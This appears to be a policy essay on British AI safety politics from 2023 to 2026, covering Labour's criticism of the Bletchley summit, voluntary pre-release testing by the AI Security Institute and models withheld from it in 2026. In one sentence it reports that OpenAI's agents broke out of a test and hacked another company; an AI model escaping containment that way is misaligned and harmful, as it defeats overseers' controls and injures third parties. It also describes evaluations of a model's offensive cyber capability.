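Burnham gave his own answer to another committee of MPs on 30 November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools had probably assisted. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. He wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

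These principles were to come before any dedicated AI bill. Burnham promised to pass the cyber bill, which was still before Parliament. He also asked the companies to be transparent and work with the AI Security Institute. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, replied the next day that "principles are not laws" and that Labour was still refusing to commit to new laws.

The argument for seeking international rules first is similar to Sunak's. Rules that the companies' own governments accept would bind them far better than a British Act, but this approach makes British policy depend on other governments' consent. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) supported using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, but warned that Britain needed the support of both Washington and Beijing. The G20 leaders are not due to meet in Manchester until November 2027,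 according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), more than three years after Labour won the election.

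## Labour's criticism of the Bletchley summit and the record of voluntary testing

Labour made two complaints about the Bletchley Park summit in the autumn of 2023. In October its junior spokespeople said that Sunak was concentrating on the wrong dangers. In November Kyle accepted Sunak's warnings but said he was doing too little about them.

### Too narrow and too weak

At Labour's conference in Liverpool that October, Matt Rodda complained that ministers were "looking at one aspect of AI rather than the whole piece" and neglecting its economic potential, according to UKTN's *Labour slams ‘tech bro’ Sunak’s approach to AI*. Alex Davies-Jones told another fringe event that the summit had "lost its way a little bit". She wanted to hear less about AI "blowing up the world" and more about jobs, data privacy, disinformation and bias.

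The summit was narrow. A month later, according to Hansard, the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked Donelan why it had left out the creative industries. She answered that a two-day meeting on frontier AI couldn't include everybody, and that ministers had met separately with the creative sector beforehand. That seems a reasonable defence, since the governments that came were unlikely to settle copyright and job losses in the same two days.

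On the summit's last day, Kyle called Sunak an "inaction man" who had wasted a chance to lead the world on regulation, LBC reported. Starmer accused the prime minister of "fanboying" over Elon Musk, whom Sunak had interviewed on stage after the summit with what Dawood described as softball questions. The jibe had some substance, because the new institute was supposed to test models from Musk's company xAI, among others.

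A party can consistently hold both views. In February 2024, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, made both criticisms in PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*. He said the government's approach was too "narrowly focused" on the most advanced systems and too dependent on the companies' goodwill. But anyone who holds both views should want a law that is broad as well as binding. Kyle's proposed law would have covered only a handful of frontier developers, so it would have been about as narrow as the summit.

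The change of tone is harder to defend. On 9 November, Rodda quoted Sunak's warnings about chemical and biological weapons in the Commons and said they demanded urgent action from any government. A month earlier he had thought the summit's emphasis on such threats unhelpful, and Davies-Jones had joked about them. Sunak's speech of 26 October probably explains some of the shift, since it let Labour quote the prime minister's own fears and ask why there was no legislation. Even so, the party never quite settled how much weight to give these threats. Dawood's article that month described Kyle's frontier rules, but it also quoted Kirsty Innes of Labour Together praising the party for caring about people's lives "here and now" instead of what might happen in 50 years.

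### Labour's exclusion from the summit

Labour also complained that the government had shut it out. In PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*, Davies-Jones said ministers had told the party nothing and it was "being left in the dark". She was getting her news from contacts in industry and universities, most of whom had not been invited either. Kyle confirmed that neither the opposition frontbench nor its staff had been invited. He spoke at an independent fringe event and met many of the delegates privately. He said most of them were keen to deal with both parties.

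Governments don't usually take their opponents to diplomatic meetings, and the Scottish National Party complained that ministers had left out the devolved governments too. But an election was due by January 2025 and Labour was far ahead in the polls, so it would probably soon be responsible for the institute and the later summits. Briefing Labour privately would have been sensible and would have taken ministers little effort.

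Davies-Jones also passed on industry predictions that attendance would be "patchy" and the event a "damp squib". The attendance prediction was wrong at least about the most important countries, the United States and China, which both came. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit blasted a ‘damp squib’ by Labour* (2024) reports that at Labour's 2024 conference, after the election, the backbencher Steve Race also called the summit a damp squib that "didn't go anywhere", although he thought the Conservatives had been right to try.

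Race was too harsh, because most of the frontier companies had made promises about testing and transparency at a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Rodda had welcomed the plan for that summit. Sunak called the general election on its second day, so it had little chance to become an issue between the parties. The following month, Kyle promised to build on the voluntary code, in effect accepting what the summits had produced.

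### Rodda's two questions

Donelan reported to the Commons on the Bletchley summit on 9 November 2023. Rodda, replying for Labour, was friendlier than the party's remarks before the summit might suggest. He supported the creation of the AI Safety Institute and hoped the next summits would bring more agreement. He asked who would look for uses of AI in public services now that the institute was taking the taskforce's experts. He also asked how much computing power the institute could already use, because Britain had recently had less than Finland or Italy. Donelan answered the question about computing by citing £900 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and £300 million for facilities in Cambridge and Bristol.

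Rodda then asked how the government would make a new company with advanced capabilities join the voluntary testing scheme, and whether there was any mechanism to stop a company leaving if it no longer wanted to cooperate. He pointed out that the King's Speech included a bill on pedicabs in London but none on frontier AI.

Donelan didn't answer either question. She said that Britain already had plenty of regulators, that the testing agreement was "monumental", and that legislation would be too slow. This explained why she preferred an agreement to a law, but Rodda had asked what would happen if the agreement broke down. Ministers couldn't compel any company to comply, and would have had to pass a law if one refused. The government more or less conceded this the following February, when it made doubts about the companies' voluntary commitments one of its conditions for legislating.

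On Donelan's own timetable, that fallback could be too slow. If a law takes a year and new models come out every six months, a company that stopped cooperating could release two generations of models before Parliament passed a law. Birtwistle similarly argued in February that the government shouldn't wait for companies to stop cooperating before equipping itself to respond.

Donelan had warned in her statement that the opposition would ask for a "one-size-fits-all" law. This was unfair to Kyle's plan, which applied to very few companies. His plan would also have addressed Rodda's questions for any developer based in Britain, because a legal duty covers new companies automatically and they cannot withdraw from it. For developers based abroad, Labour had no better answer than Donelan.

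### What the institute got to test

Early signs from voluntary testing were poor. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee, chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark, was worried in May 2024 by Politico's reports that the AI Safety Institute couldn't get access to some developers' models. Because testing was voluntary, public embarrassment was about the only sanction available. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that failed to submit its models for testing before release, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*.

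Access then improved a good deal. In November 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart shared results from tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release the previous month. The tests were separate but complementary and covered the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and its safety, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). By September 2025 Anthropic was letting both governments' testers into its systems at several stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) reports that the testers found security vulnerabilities in both companies' systems. A developer benefits when skilled outsiders find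 its faults first, which helps to explain why the arrangement lasted.

Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that campaigners were worried Google DeepMind was failing to keep its commitments by releasing new models in an unusual way.

The institute's biggest success came in April 2026, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. No other body outside America had the chance to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, and the institute published its findings within a week. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.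 Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' hacking exercises. In a Lords exchange on AI and national security in June 2026, a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and its sister model Fable before their release.

For about two and a half years after Bletchley, Donelan's agreement worked better than Rodda's questions had implied it would. It gave British officials early knowledge of a serious threat without requiring an Act of Parliament.

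### The models withheld in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times, which revealed this, reported that comparable American bodies had received the model. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the British testers before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

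Anthropic gave no public reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company's launch announcement, which said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model and that Anthropic was working with the American government to widen access. Anthropic had broken no rule in Britain and faced no penalty there. The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company. It said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just before its release.

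TNW suggested waiting for the next launches to see whether this was an exception. They came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026), drawing on a Politico story, reported that the White House had asked both firms to keep these models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Astra, unless the Americans had already finished testing it.

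Rodda had asked what would happen if a company decided it no longer wanted to cooperate. His worry was justified, though he had the cause slightly wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the institute for years, and seem to have pulled back because their own government wanted to test their models first. American testing was also voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to submit models for 30 days before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But Washington had also restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month, cutting off foreign users, so the companies knew it had power over them that Britain lacked.

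It's not obvious that Kyle's law would have changed the outcome. If it had required testing before a model's release in Britain, it wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. It might have mattered for the models released on 22 September, since the companies would have had to choose between satisfying the White House and selling in Britain straight away, though they might have just launched later in Britain.

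Commentators drew opposite lessons. TNW quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, saying that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that depended on the AI Security Institute for more than another two years "unserious", because America increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If McBride is right, a British law could require companies to hand over models that the US government won't let them share.

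By September 2026, Labour MPs were putting Rodda's questions to a Labour government. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who had become chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company in July. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether he was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan had already indicated in August that tighter rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public (McCann, *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*, 2026). On 23 September, the day after the new models came out, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, in a letter that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which was much the same position as the Conservatives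 had held in February 2024.

Byrne's committee had trouble getting answers itself. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, for a meeting in July, and wrote again on 7 September to ask for one urgently. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models before release, ensure that companies disclosed incidents, or ensure that anybody acted when the institute and a developer disagreed about a model's safety. Even when cooperation was good, a company could let the institute test a model and then ignore what it found.

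Anthropic also politely refused the committee, which had asked about the redactions in a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White said that the company greatly valued its work with the institute but would not give MPs the missing passages, which were commercially sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

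According to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister told the Commons on 3 December that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", though he didn't say that it tested all of them.

### Whether America and Europe had already acted

Labour also argued that Britain was falling behind governments that had already acted. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records Kyle telling the Commons on 21 February 2024 that the government itself thought every country would need mandatory reporting of frontier AI, and adding, "The United States has already done it. The EU has already done it." Donelan replied that she would take no lectures from Labour, and pointed to her institute and its testing. She did not dispute his claims about the United States and the EU, although one of them was wrong.

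Kyle was right about the United States. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents wide powers over industry. It required companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. That threshold was above the estimated figure for any model then public, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower. The duty, which was close to Kyle's own plan, took effect in late January 2024, a few weeks before he spoke.

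The European Union had not yet "done it" when Kyle asked his question. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, but the European Parliament didn't approve it until 13 March 2024, three weeks after he spoke. Rodda had been more careful a fortnight before Kyle's question, when he told PoliticsHome that the EU was "currently finalising legislation". The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, when Labour had been in government for 13 months, and companies with models already on the market got two more years to comply. The duties for the most powerful models include notifying the European Commission, testing for serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

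Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. One could take this as support for Donelan, since if Britain had copied Washington in 2023, their policies would soon have differed. But it also supports Kyle's preference for an Act of Parliament, which a new prime minister can't revoke alone.

The EU's AI Act has lasted longer, though not every European body has had early access to American models. TNW reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks and still didn't have Mythos 5.1. The European Commission, not ENISA, enforces the Act's rules on these models, so ENISA's experience isn't a fair test of the Act. The Commission has only been able to fine the models' developers since August 2026.
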